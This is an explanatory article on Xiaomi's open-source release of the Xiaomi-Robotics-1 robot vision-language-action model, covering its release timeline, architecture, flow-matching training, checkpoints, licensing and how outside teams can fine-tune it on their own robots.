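# The open-source release of Xiaomi-Robotics-1: weights, post-training, inference and evaluation code

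## What Xiaomi released, and when

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot to carry out. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars, described the model in a technical report on 16 July 2026 and announced its open-source release on 5 August. According to TechNode, in *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release covers the process from training on a real robot to deployment and includes code for benchmark evaluations. An outside robotics team can therefore start with a model already trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation, train it a little further on its own robot and tasks, and run it, without first gathering anywhere near that much data.

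### Images and words in, movements out

Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action model (VLA). A common way to build one is to take a vision-language model, which has already learned to describe scenes and answer questions about them from pictures and text, and add a second network that produces actions. Xiaomi built its previous robot model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, this way. It combines Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an existing vision-language model, with an action network that Xiaomi trained from scratch (Xiaomi, 2026, project page). Together they have 4.7 billion parameters.

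Such a model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted in one pass. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the model predicts the next chunk.

What counts as an action depends on the robot. Roboticists call a robot's particular body, with its arms, grippers, cameras and base, its embodiment. A number that turns the left wrist of a two-armed robot on wheels has no counterpart on a single arm bolted to a bench, and a wrist camera gives a very different picture from a head camera. So a VLA that works well on one embodiment may do nothing sensible on another until someone trains it on data from the new one.

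To use a VLA, a team needs both the code, which lays out the calculation, and the weights, which are the learned numbers that go into it. Developers save the weights at chosen points in training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. One model can have many checkpoints, so news that its weights are out is incomplete without saying which ones. On 1 May 2026 Xiaomi had six checkpoints of Robotics-0 on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. One was labelled "Pretrain", and the other five were for particular simulated tests: one for LIBERO, two for CALVIN and two for SimplerEnv. Each has about five billion parameters, but their uses differ. Somebody with a new robot would start from the "Pretrain" checkpoint, while the LIBERO one is mainly useful for checking Xiaomi's LIBERO score.

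### Why robot data is scarce

In *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, 辛 (2026) contrasts the nearly free internet data used to train language models with robot data, which requires specific hardware, real environments and human operators. The operators collect data by teleoperation, guiding the robot through a task by remote control while the system records images and movements. Each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time, and someone has to reset the objects between attempts. A single robot recording eight hours a day would need about 34 years to reach 100,000 hours. For Robotics-0, Xiaomi collected 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding this way.

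Xiaomi reached that figure by collecting the data without robots. A person does the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera, and the device records video and the gripper's movements. Such recordings are called UMI data, after the Universal Manipulation Interface, and Xiaomi's term for this approach is "embodiment-free". According to the Robotics-1 project page (Xiaomi, 2026), the collection covers more than 1,700 scenarios across homes, commercial premises, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. It could be so varied in large part because nobody had to get a robot into any of these places.

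One drawback of UMI recordings is that they capture the gripper's path but nothing about the arm that would have to move it. A person can reach around the back of a sofa at an angle that a given robot arm can't manage, and can step sideways where a robot has to drive its base. A later stage of training has to supply this missing information about the arm and base.

The recordings also needed words, because video and gripper paths alone do not tie a movement to anything a person might ask for. Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of fixed length and had a vision-language model write, for each clip, how the grippers and the objects they touched changed between its beginning and its end. The automatic labelling of all 100,000 hours took less than two weeks, according to 辛. (One person watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need the same 34 years as the robot.)

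### Pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, uses the UMI data. According to *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, the model receives the current images and a language description, and has to predict a sequence of actions that takes the scene from its present state to the target state. A description might read "the gripper closes on the shoe and the shoe moves from the floor to the shelf" (an invented example), whereas a person would normally tell a robot to "put the shoes away".

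Xiaomi's post-training, the second stage, has two purposes. One is to close that gap, which Xiaomi calls instruction alignment. The other, embodiment alignment, is to map what the model learned from handheld grippers onto actual robots. This stage uses roughly 10,000 hours of data, a tenth of the pre-training volume. More than 7,200 of those hours come from Xiaomi's own robots working in real homes, on tasks such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. The rest is robot data that others had already published, which Xiaomi filtered, and a set of high-quality UMI recordings to which people added instructions by hand. Xiaomi says the resulting model can carry out a wide range of household tasks in rooms and with objects that were not in its training data, which is what the company means by "out-of-the-box".

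Xiaomi justifies its large-scale pre-training by arguing that the benefit carries through to the robot. It trained versions of the model on 2,500 to 20,000 hours of UMI data, with sizes from 2 billion to 10 billion parameters. As data and model size increased, errors in the predicted actions fell and success on real tasks rose, 凤凰网科技 reported in *小米发布机器人基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). This is decent evidence that more data helps up to 20,000 hours, but that is only a fifth of the full collection, so it is unclear how much the remaining 80,000 hours added. Because Xiaomi trained Robotics-1 in several sizes, results for a large version may not hold for a smaller one.

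Users then fine-tune the model by recording demonstrations of their own task on their own robot and continuing training from an existing checkpoint. Xiaomi reports that a few hours of demonstrations per task can be enough for Robotics-1 to learn jobs like refilling a printer or loading laundry.

Xiaomi uses "post-training" in two senses. On the Robotics-0 page, it means fine-tuning the model for one specific task. On the Robotics-1 page, it means the general second stage of training on 10,000 hours of mixed data. In the August announcement, Xiaomi refers to "post-training on real robots" (真机后训练), which could mean either. The Robotics-0 release suggests fine-tuning, because the code Xiaomi published as post-training for that model was for teaching it a single task from 20 hours of recordings. Fine-tuning code is also what a team with its own robot would want. From here on, "Xiaomi's post-training"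 means the company's own second stage, and "fine-tuning" means what an outside team does with a released checkpoint.

### From February to August

Xiaomi introduced Robotics-0 on 12 February 2026 as an open-source VLA with an emphasis on real-time execution. Xiaomi trained it mostly on robot data, using about 200 million timesteps of robot trajectories (a timestep is one instant in a recording) and more than 80 million samples of images with text, with no UMI stage. Xiaomi added the complete post-training pipeline on 27 April. BestHub's *Xiaomi‑Robotics‑0*, a repost of a Xiaomi article, lists its contents as the data-processing pipeline, the training scripts and the inference code, which runs a trained model.

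Xiaomi demonstrated the pipeline on the fiddly task of putting earbuds into their charging case, where the left and right buds have separate slots. After training on 20 hours of data, the robot inserted three sets in a row without a failure. Three sets are too few to measure reliability well, but the demonstration gave outsiders an example of the whole process, from recordings to a working robot.

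Xiaomi presented Robotics-1 on 16 July, two days after publishing results from its humanoid robot in a car factory and one day after presenting a scene-generation model named Xiaomi-Robotics-U0. There was nothing to download yet. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* by Xiaomi Robotics (2026), states that "Code and model checkpoints will be released", but on 22 July its Hugging Face page still listed no model.

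Press reports described Xiaomi's promise slightly differently. *小米发布具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, said Xiaomi would open-source the code and weights in full in the near future. The July report by 凤凰网科技 said Xiaomi would release them 陆续 (one after another). If the second wording is accurate, the August release may not be the last.

Xiaomi announced the release on the afternoon of 5 August, on its technology news account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. IT之家 reported at 15:40 Beijing time that Xiaomi had "just" made the announcement (*小米具身基座模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-1 正式开源*, 2026). Nine minutes later, 凤凰网科技 reported that the project's code was already live on Hugging Face and GitHub. Developers often upload files somewhat before announcing them, so the repository's dated history is a better guide than the announcement date for a team that needs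 to know exactly which version it has.

Xiaomi open-sourced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 twenty days after publishing its report. The more useful change from Robotics-0 is that the training code came with the announcement instead of ten weeks later. During those ten weeks, Robotics-0 users could run the model but had no official pipeline for adapting it.

Xiaomi has also released two scene-generation models, which create or alter images like those a robot's cameras record. The images are used for training, and the models do not control a robot. In July, Xiaomi (2026) published a technical report and inference code for U0, along with the weights of the model and a faster variant. Its successor, U1, which edits a scene consistently across the head and wrist cameras, came out in early December, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026).

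### The components and the licence

According to 凤凰网科技, whose report appears to stay close to the company's own wording, Xiaomi said the August release covers the complete process from post-training on real robots to deployment of the model, and also provides evaluation code for the relevant benchmarks. The release therefore has three pieces of code, one each for post-training, deployment and evaluation.

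The code for training on real robots has to convert a team's recordings into the format the network expects, then adjust a checkpoint's weights until its predicted actions match the recorded ones. The deployment code loads the finished checkpoint, gives it images and an instruction, and sends the resulting action chunks to the robot. The evaluation code runs a checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Xiaomi's July results come from four simulated benchmarks (RoboCasa, RoboCasa365, VLABench and RoboDojo), so a team can in principle check such scores without owning a robot.

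That sentence does not list the weights separately, but they are part of the "model" that Xiaomi declared open. The company had promised them by name in July, and the August announcement also points to Hugging Face, where Xiaomi keeps the Robotics-0 checkpoints. The sentence also omits pre-training, and nothing else in the announcement suggests it was released. The released process starts after Xiaomi's large-scale training.

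Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网科技 named a licence in August, and "open-source" in a headline does not establish what a company may do with the files. Some licences for model weights forbid commercial use or put conditions on passing on a modified version, and developers sometimes publish code and weights under different terms. The terms are in the licence file in the GitHub repository and the licence entry for each checkpoint on Hugging Face, and a team planning a product should read both before it spends money on collecting demonstrations. Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026) gives U1's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification, but that licence does not cover Robotics-1.

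## The weights: what the released model computes

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 consists of two networks that run one after the other. Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's vision-language model, takes in the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, a diffusion transformer, then uses Qwen3-VL's internal results to produce an action chunk.

Anyone could assemble a similar pair of networks from public parts, but it would perform much worse without Xiaomi's training. Xiaomi tested something close to this by post-training a version with about five billion parameters directly from Qwen3-VL's original weights, skipping the pre-training on actions. That model completed 26% of trials on four household tasks, while the same design with 20,000 hours of pre-training completed 75%.

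### From images and words to an action chunk

Suppose the instruction is "put the shoe on the shelf". Qwen3-VL divides each camera image into small patches and converts both the patches and the words of the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network can process. *Focus and Follow* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup for another model, π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, in which each image yields 256 patch tokens and three cameras yield 768.

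The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer they exchange information by a calculation called attention. Every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of that other token's value it mixes in. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the result is

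$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If there were only two patches, one of the shoe with a matching score of 2 and one of the wall with a score of 0, the weights $w_j$ would be 0.88 and 0.12. The result would consist mostly of information about the shoe.

Robotics-1 stores the keys and values that Qwen3-VL computes in these layers and passes them to the diffusion transformer, whereas a chatbot would use the final layer's output to write a reply. The diffusion transformer has its own tokens for the future actions in the chunk. These tokens attend to the stored keys and values, so the action computed for the moment of grasping can depend on the image patches that show the shoe and on the word "shoe" in the instruction.

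The result is a grid of numbers with one row per instant and one column per quantity the robot controls. A column might represent a change in the gripper's position or the angle of a joint, depending on the embodiment and the coordinates chosen for fine-tuning.

For each chunk, Qwen3-VL runs once and the diffusion transformer runs five times. Qwen3-VL doesn't need to run again because the images and the instruction stay the same during those five runs. Repeating only the smaller network saves time, which is limited while the robot is moving.

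### Turning noise into a movement

Those five runs carry out flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a valid action. The network predicts the velocity, which is the direction and speed of the movement.

Training begins with a recorded action chunk $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape. The training code picks a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

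$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a$$

At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded action. The straight path between them has the constant velocity $a-\epsilon$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared difference between that velocity and the network's prediction $v_\theta$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c) - (a-\epsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

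Here $c$ stands for the conditioning from the images and the instruction, $\theta$ for the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over recordings, noise and times.

For example, if a chunk were a single number, with noise −0.5 and recorded action 1.0, the ideal velocity would be 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. If the code picks $\tau=0.4$, the mixture is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.1. The network receives 0.1 and 0.4 along with the conditioning, and should output 1.5. If it outputs 1.2, the loss for this example is 0.3² = 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

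On the robot there is no recorded action to aim for. The program draws noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves a fifth of the way along and repeats. This is Euler's method with five steps:

$$x_{\tau+0.2} = x_\tau + 0.2\, v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c)$$

With a constant velocity of 1.5, each step adds 0.3. The number goes from −0.5 to −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and finally 1.0.

One step of size 1 would have given the same answer here, but Xiaomi takes five because there is often more than one good action. When a cup stands in front of the gripper, for example, half the recorded demonstrations might pass it on the right (1.0) and half on the left (−1.0). A network trained only to minimize the squared error of its predicted action would output the average, 0, and drive the gripper into the cup.

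Flow matching can avoid this if it takes enough steps. When the noise comes from a standard bell curve, the ideal velocity can be calculated at every point. Starting again from −0.5, the number moves in five steps to approximately −0.40, −0.33, −0.34, −0.60 and −1.00. It first moves towards the middle because both routes are still almost equally likely, then shifts left as the left-hand route becomes much more likely. Starting from +0.5, it would end on the right. A single step from −0.5 would land exactly on 0.

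So the same images and instruction can produce different movements on different runs. The number of steps is a compromise between accuracy and computing time, and it varies between VLAs. Guo and colleagues used a π0.5 setup with ten steps.

### A second action predictor

Xiaomi also trains Qwen3-VL to predict actions directly, as an auxiliary training signal. The diffusion transformer still generates the robot's movements. Predicting actions encourages the vision-language model to keep information that describing a picture rarely requires, such as the exact distance between the gripper and a shoe.

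The auxiliary predictor has the same problem with the cup, which can be passed on either side, so it produces $K$ candidate chunks at once. Training compares all of them with the recorded action and adjusts only the closest.

If two candidates start at −0.2 and 0.3, a demonstration at 1.0 is 1.2 away from the first and 0.7 from the second, so training moves only the second, towards 1.0. A demonstration at −1.0 is closer to the first, so training moves that one left. Over many demonstrations, one candidate comes to represent each route. If training moved both every time, both would end up near the middle.

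The predictor also outputs a score for each candidate, which is used to rank the candidates after training, when there is no recorded action to compare them with. During training, the best candidate is the one closest to the recorded action. A candidate that was seldom the closest has had little training and may be nonsense.

The diffusion transformer can attend to the image and instruction tokens in Qwen3-VL, but a mask blocks its attention to the auxiliary predictor's tokens, so it can't use the predictor's ready-made candidates. Xiaomi's researchers suspect that without the mask, the diffusion transformer would largely copy the candidates and not learn to use the images and words itself. This is plausible, since copying a rough answer is an easy way to reduce the loss early in training.

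The released weights cannot settle this question. The model was trained with the mask, so removing the mask afterwards would only feed the diffusion transformer tokens it never learned to use. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in the mask and comparing them on a robot.

If the image and instruction tokens do not attend to the auxiliary tokens either, the mask lets a team leave out the auxiliary predictor when it runs the robot, and the movements will be the same.

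### Three sizes

Xiaomi built the model in three sizes, which it calls 2B, 5B and 10B, with 2.6 billion, 5.1 billion and 10.5 billion parameters. Most of these parameters probably belong to the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL in versions of roughly 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, among others. If Xiaomi used these three versions, in order of size, Qwen3-VL accounts for at least three quarters of the parameters in each variant. The diffusion transformer and the auxiliary predictor make up the rest.

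Each parameter commonly takes two bytes, so the weights of the 5.1B variant take up about 10 GB of memory. Quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely, reduces this.

| Variant | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 5.2 GB | 2.6 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 5.1B | 10.2 GB | 5.1 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 10.5B | 21.0 GB | 10.5 GB | 5.3 GB |

These estimates cover only the weights. Running the model also takes memory for the images, the stored keys and values, and intermediate results. Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running it.

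To compare model sizes on real robots, Xiaomi pre-trained each variant, including the 10.5B one, on only 20,000 hours of UMI data. These experiments therefore don't imply that a 10.5B model trained on the full 100,000 hours exists or is available to download.

### Which checkpoints are public

At least one general-purpose checkpoint is public. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own in varied surroundings, compares Robotics-1 with other models. Its researchers fine-tuned "from the released Xiaomi Robotics-1 base checkpoint" in October, two months after Xiaomi's announcement, and adapted the model to the whole-body controls of the G1 robot.

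That description doesn't specify the model's size or training stage. "Base" could mean a model that has only been pre-trained on data from handheld grippers, or one that Xiaomi has also post-trained. *RobotAgentBench* uses "base" for the starting checkpoints of several companies' models, whatever their training history.

The released weights are more likely those of the post-trained model. Xiaomi started from that model in its own experiments on new tasks, such as refilling a printer, and TechNode described the open-sourced model as having gone through both stages. But this is uncertain, because Xiaomi labelled the general checkpoint of its earlier model, Robotics-0, "Pretrain".

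The evidence for Robotics-1 checkpoints tuned to a benchmark is indirect. Guo and colleagues report results for Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, after what they call a few fine-tuning steps. In their comparison, ordinary fine-tuning nearly matched Xiaomi's published scores. A few steps seem unlikely to get a general model that far on an unfamiliar simulated robot, so they may well have started from a checkpoint that Xiaomi had already trained for RoboCasa365. Xiaomi did release such benchmark checkpoints for Robotics-0.

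The August announcement, as 凤凰网科技 and TechNode reported it, lists no checkpoints and does not specify whether the release includes all three sizes or separate pre-trained and post-trained versions. A team should check the model cards on Hugging Face before planning its hardware around a particular variant.

The file size can help check which of the three variants was downloaded. At two bytes per parameter, they are about 5, 10 and 21 GB. The size doesn't indicate the training stage, because more training changes the parameters' values but normally not their number.

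What a checkpoint can be used for depends heavily on its training stage. A checkpoint with only pre-training lacks the training with robots and ordinary instructions that Xiaomi's post-training provides. One tuned for RoboCasa365 is specialised for simulated kitchens and may have lost some of its ability to control a real robot in a living room.

### Inspecting and changing the model

Because Xiaomi released the weights of Robotics-1, outsiders can read and change every intermediate result the model computes. With only an online service, they could have sent it images and received actions, but nothing more. Guo and colleagues used the weights to both read and change intermediate results.

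A VLA normally uses as many patches for a blank wall as for the object it is about to grasp. The method is meant to give the important parts of the image more patches without increasing the total. It finds those parts by tracing attention backwards through the network, from the action tokens to the image patches. Each layer's attention weights form a table $A$ of how much each token draws on every other. The method adds the identity matrix $I$ to each table, because a token also carries its own information forward, then rescales the rows so that each sums to 1 and multiplies the tables of all the layers together. The product is an estimate of how much each patch contributed to the action.

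The method then resamples the next camera image, distributing 65% of the samples according to the attention and 35% evenly across the image so that no part of the scene disappears. If all the attention fell on one tenth of the image's width, that tenth would receive 68.5% of the samples across the width and each of the other nine tenths would receive 3.5%. The method uses attention from the previous decision because attention changes little from one moment to the next and recomputing it would take an extra run of the model.

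This raised Robotics-1's overall success rate on RoboCasa365 from 57.4% to 59.9%. Most of the gain came from single-skill tasks of a kind found in the training data, where success rose from 80.2% to 84.1%. Success on unfamiliar combinations of skills rose only from 32.1% to 33.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with 800 trials in that group. Fine-tuning without the new patches left all three groups of tasks within half a percentage point of Xiaomi's figures, so the extra training does not explain the overall improvement.

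The same method nearly doubled π0.5's success rate, from 16.9% to 32.5%. A shortage of visual detail seems to have hurt that model more than Robotics-1, whose remaining failures on unfamiliar combinations must mostly have other causes. Guo and colleagues tested Robotics-1 only in simulation and used π0.5 for their trials on a real arm.

Reading out internal values in this way is a form of probing. A well-known limitation is that a patch can receive a lot of attention without affecting the action much. To test a patch's effect, researchers use ablation, in which they remove or block one part of the input or network and measure what changes.

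For example, a team could block the diffusion transformer's attention to the instruction tokens. If the robot still reaches for the shoe, the scene alone was enough to prompt that movement, and the robot might also reach for the shoe when asked for the book next to it. The runs with and without the block have to start from the same noise, because different noise can lead flow matching to a different action, such as going around the other side of a cup.

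A team can also use the noise to see how much the model's output varies, by keeping the images and the instruction fixed, drawing a hundred different starting points and comparing the hundred chunks. If the chunks nearly coincide, the model has one movement for that input. If they form two groups, it has two ways of doing the task. A wide scatter may mean that the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

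Alibaba has published the original Qwen3-VL weights, so a team can also subtract them from the corresponding part of Robotics-1 to see which layers Xiaomi's training changed most. If only one general checkpoint is available, though, the team can't separate the changes made in pre-training from those made in post-training.

Quantization lets the model fit into a smaller computer on the robot but introduces small errors in the predicted velocities. The five flow-matching steps of 0.2 add up to 1, so a velocity that is always too low by 0.1 gives a final action that is too low by 0.1. An error that goes unnoticed when the robot picks up a cushion may be enough to jam a sheet of paper in a printer, so a quantized model needs testing on the actual job.

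The work on the G1 for RobotAgentBench shows that outsiders can connect the released model to a different robot's state and action channels and continue training it. They can also replace the diffusion transformer, or add a network that takes Qwen3-VL's tokens as input and predicts, for example, whether a grasp is about to fail.

### What the weights leave out

Nobody can tell from the weights which homes, objects or tasks appeared in the 100,000 hours of training data, which recordings Xiaomi discarded, or how often the automatic labels were wrong. A team could measure how clumsily the model handles glass jars, for example, and still not know whether jars were rare in the data, badly labelled, or hard to see.

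This also makes it difficult to judge Xiaomi's claims about unfamiliar rooms and objects. Outsiders can test the model in a room that Xiaomi has certainly never recorded, such as their own kitchen, but they can't search the weights to find out whether the training data included similar kitchens. There are statistical methods for guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data, but the results are uncertain, and the methods require a candidate recording to test.

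The diffusion transformer's outputs may need converting to physical units before a robot can use them, because training code usually rescales actions so that all the quantities have a similar range. An output of 1.0 might correspond to two centimetres or to twenty. The conversion factors are in the files that accompany a checkpoint. If they are missing or belong to another robot, the arm will move to the wrong place even if the weights are good.

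## Post-training code: fitting the model to a robot and a task

The training code in the August release is most likely for fine-tuning, where an outside team might have ten hours of demonstrations of a single task. Xiaomi's own post-training used a thousand times as much data and determined how the model represents movements and what kind of instructions it was trained to follow. If a team's demonstrations follow other conventions, the model has to relearn much of what it has already learned.

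### What Xiaomi's post-training put into the model

According to Xiaomi's technical report, the company recorded 7,200 hours of data on two-armed robots and mobile manipulators (arms on a driving base). People cut the videos into segments, and Qwen3.5, a newer Alibaba model, wrote an instruction for each one. The hand-labelled UMI recordings add at least 1,000 hours. The rest came from three public datasets: Bridge V2, recorded with a small tabletop arm; RT-1, which Google recorded on mobile robots in office kitchens; and DROID, which many laboratories recorded with the same single-arm setup.

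Out of every 100 training samples, 85 come from Xiaomi's own robots, 5 from the labelled UMI recordings, 5 from the public robot data and 5 from images with text, which involve no actions. If the public data makes up the remaining 1,800 hours or so, an hour on one of Xiaomi's robots is sampled about 2.4 times as often as an hour of UMI recording and about four times as often as an hour of public data. A team with a two-armed robot on wheels therefore probably starts with a better-suited model than a team with a single arm on a bench.

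The images with text help Qwen3-VL keep its general knowledge of pictures and language while it learns about actions. The full loss, which Xiaomi used in both pre-training and post-training, is

$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + L_{\text{regression}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $L_{\text{flow}}$ is the diffusion transformer's error in predicting velocities, $L_{\text{regression}}$ is the auxiliary predictor's error, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the error in predicting the next piece of a text. There is some evidence from the predecessor that this works. Xiaomi found that the pre-trained Robotics-0, which also trained on images with text, matched its original vision-language model on several general benchmarks.

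Fine-tuning on a single task removes this protection. If every demonstration has the instruction "refill the printer", the instruction no longer helps predict the action, and the model can reduce its loss just as well by ignoring it. Including demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene makes the instruction useful for predicting the action again.

The commands that Xiaomi used in post-training are specific. One in the labelled UMI data begins "Pick up the pink pillow from the left side of the sofa" and then specifies where to put it. Others specify a particular shelf or which hand to use. A team would do well to write its own instructions in similar detail, at least at first, since "tidy up" is much less specific than these examples.

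### What a recording has to contain

The data format, training command and hardware requirements have to come from the GitHub repository, because neither 凤凰网科技 nor TechNode gave them in their reports on the August release. Xiaomi's technical report gives several requirements the data must meet, whatever its file format.

A training example contains the camera images at one instant, the instruction, the robot's state and the action chunk that followed. The state is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as how far each gripper is open. The diffusion transformer receives the state along with Qwen3-VL's stored keys and values. An example can begin at any instant, so ten hours of demonstrations sampled ten times a second yield 360,000 examples, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

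Xiaomi removed idle stretches from its recordings, and a team should probably do the same. If an operator tends to hesitate just before grasping a sheet of paper, a model trained on those pauses may predict no movement when the gripper reaches that point. The next images then look the same, so the model predicts no movement again, and the robot can stay there indefinitely.

The kai0 code from the research group OpenDriveLab includes a script that downloads a ready-made dataset of three tasks. The code builds on openpi, Physical Intelligence's public code for π0.5. A sample dataset lets newcomers run the whole process before recording anything. If a later run on their own data fails, the data conversion is the first thing to suspect. The August announcement, as reported, doesn't mention a sample dataset for Robotics-1.

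### Converting movements into actions

Many robots log the angles of their joints. Robotics-1 represents arm movements by the position and orientation of the gripper, which together make up its pose, so the conversion code has to calculate poses from the joint angles. It then expresses each future pose relative to the present one:

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat T_{t+i}$$

Here $T_t$ is the gripper's present pose, measured from the robot's base, and $\hat T_{t+i}$ is the target pose $i$ steps later. Each pose is a matrix that combines a rotation $R$ with a position $p$. Multiplying out the formula gives a relative position and a relative rotation:

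$$R_t^{\top}(\hat p_{t+i}-p_t), \qquad R_t^{\top}\hat R_{t+i}$$

Suppose the gripper has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise about the vertical axis, as seen from above, and then moves 5 cm along the base's $y$ axis. The relative position is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the action is 5 cm along the gripper's own $x$ axis. If the fingers point along $x$, the model sees this as a push straight ahead. The same 5 cm by a gripper that had not turned would be a sideways movement, and the numbers would be (0, 5, 0).

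The formula does not depend on the pose of the robot's base. Moving the arm to the other end of the bench changes both poses by the same transformation $B$, and $(BT_t)^{-1}(B\hat T_{t+i})$ is still $T_t^{-1}\hat T_{t+i}$. This is a large part of why recordings from handheld grippers are useful. A handheld gripper has no base, only a tracking system with an arbitrary starting point, but its relative movements have the same form as a robot's.

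Every action in a chunk is relative to the pose at the start of the chunk. For a gripper moving forward at 1 cm per step, the first five actions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm. Many datasets instead store the difference from one step to the next, which would be 1 cm each time. If a team trains on those differences and runs the resulting model with code that expects Xiaomi's convention, the gripper will advance 1 cm and stop there for the rest of the chunk.

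Xiaomi's technical report uses "target" without defining it further, so it could mean the commanded pose or the measured one. These differ during teleoperation because the arm lags a little behind the command, and when the gripper presses on something, the commanded pose can lie beyond the surface. If a dataset contains only measured poses, a robot that follows them may press too lightly. A team should therefore record both and check which one the conversion code uses.

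Robot makers also disagree about which axis points out of the gripper. Xiaomi gave the gripper axes the same orientation in all its robot and UMI data, so that a forward movement produces similar numbers on any arm. A new robot needs the same correction. If $C$ is the fixed rotation between the maker's axes and Xiaomi's, the corrected pose is $TC$, and the action becomes

$$(T_tC)^{-1}(\hat T_{t+i}C)=C^{-1}\,a_{t+i}\,C$$

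If the team forgets this step on an arm whose $z$ axis points forward, a 5 cm push will correspond to a 5 cm movement in some other direction under the model's convention. Training will still run and the loss will still fall, because the network can learn the new convention from scratch, but the team will have used its few hours of demonstrations to reteach the model something it had already learned.

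### Robots with missing parts

Xiaomi uses the same long list of action fields for every robot. A two-armed robot on wheels fills in the fields for both arms, the waist and the base, with the waist as a change in position and the base as a velocity. A single arm on a bench leaves most of the fields unused.

Filling the gaps with zeros would teach the model that the second arm should stay still in scenes of that kind. Xiaomi instead leaves the missing values out of the loss. If $v_d$ is the predicted velocity for value $d$, and $u_d$ is the correct one, the flow-matching part becomes

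$$L_{\text{flow}}=\sum_d m_d\,(v_d-u_d)^2$$

where $m_d$ is 1 if the robot has that part and 0 if it doesn't. With a mask of 0, even a wildly wrong prediction adds nothing to the loss and leaves the weights unchanged. The network still outputs numbers for the absent arm when it runs, and the deployment code has to discard them.

A team has to put its robot's values in the same positions that Xiaomi used. Swapping the left and right arms causes no error message, since both have the same number of values. One way to catch such mistakes is to compute the released checkpoint's loss on the converted demonstrations before any post-training, then compute it again with the arms swapped or the axes rotated. If the original conversion doesn't have the lowest loss, it probably contains a mistake.

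### Putting the numbers on one scale

Before training, the code also has to rescale the actions, a step called normalization. A common method subtracts each quantity's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Xiaomi's technical report doesn't specify the method, so a team has to look it up in the code.

A team also has to choose whether to keep Xiaomi's normalization statistics or compute new ones. Suppose forward movements average zero in both datasets, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in Xiaomi's data and 2 cm in the team's printer demonstrations (these figures are invented). The released checkpoint would output 0.2 for a 2 cm movement. With the new statistics, 0.2 means only 0.4 cm, so the robot's movements start out at a fifth of the intended size, and fine-tuning has to correct them.

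Keeping the old statistics avoids that problem but turns delicate movements into very small numbers. An output error of 0.01 then corresponds to 1 mm, compared with 0.2 mm under the new statistics. This difference can decide whether a task succeeds. In Xiaomi's earbud task, the earbud has less than a millimetre of clearance in its slot, according to BestHub's repost.

New statistics can also cause problems if the robot's waist never moved during the demonstrations. The waist's standard deviation is then almost zero, and dividing by it turns sensor jitter into large, meaningless actions. Masking the waist or setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

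### Choosing settings and starting the run

A training script's configuration file usually sets the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the cameras, which action values to mask, the learning rate and the number of training steps. In its own fine-tuning experiments, Xiaomi also prepared the model for asynchronous execution, in which the robot carries out one action chunk while the model computes the next. The technical report gives no learning rate, step count or hardware for those experiments, so a team repeating them depends on the defaults in the code.

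One setting the report does give is how training picks the flow-matching time $\tau$, which runs from pure noise at 0 to the recorded action at 1:

$$u\sim\text{Beta}(1.5,\,1), \qquad \tau = 0.999\,(1-u)$$

About 65% of the time values fall below 0.5, where noise makes up more than half of the mixture. The noisy action contains little information there, so the network has to infer the general direction of the movement. Training also draws four time values for each example. Qwen3-VL, by far the larger network, runs once, and the diffusion transformer learns from four different mixtures of noise and action, which gets more training out of each compute-heavy Qwen3-VL pass.

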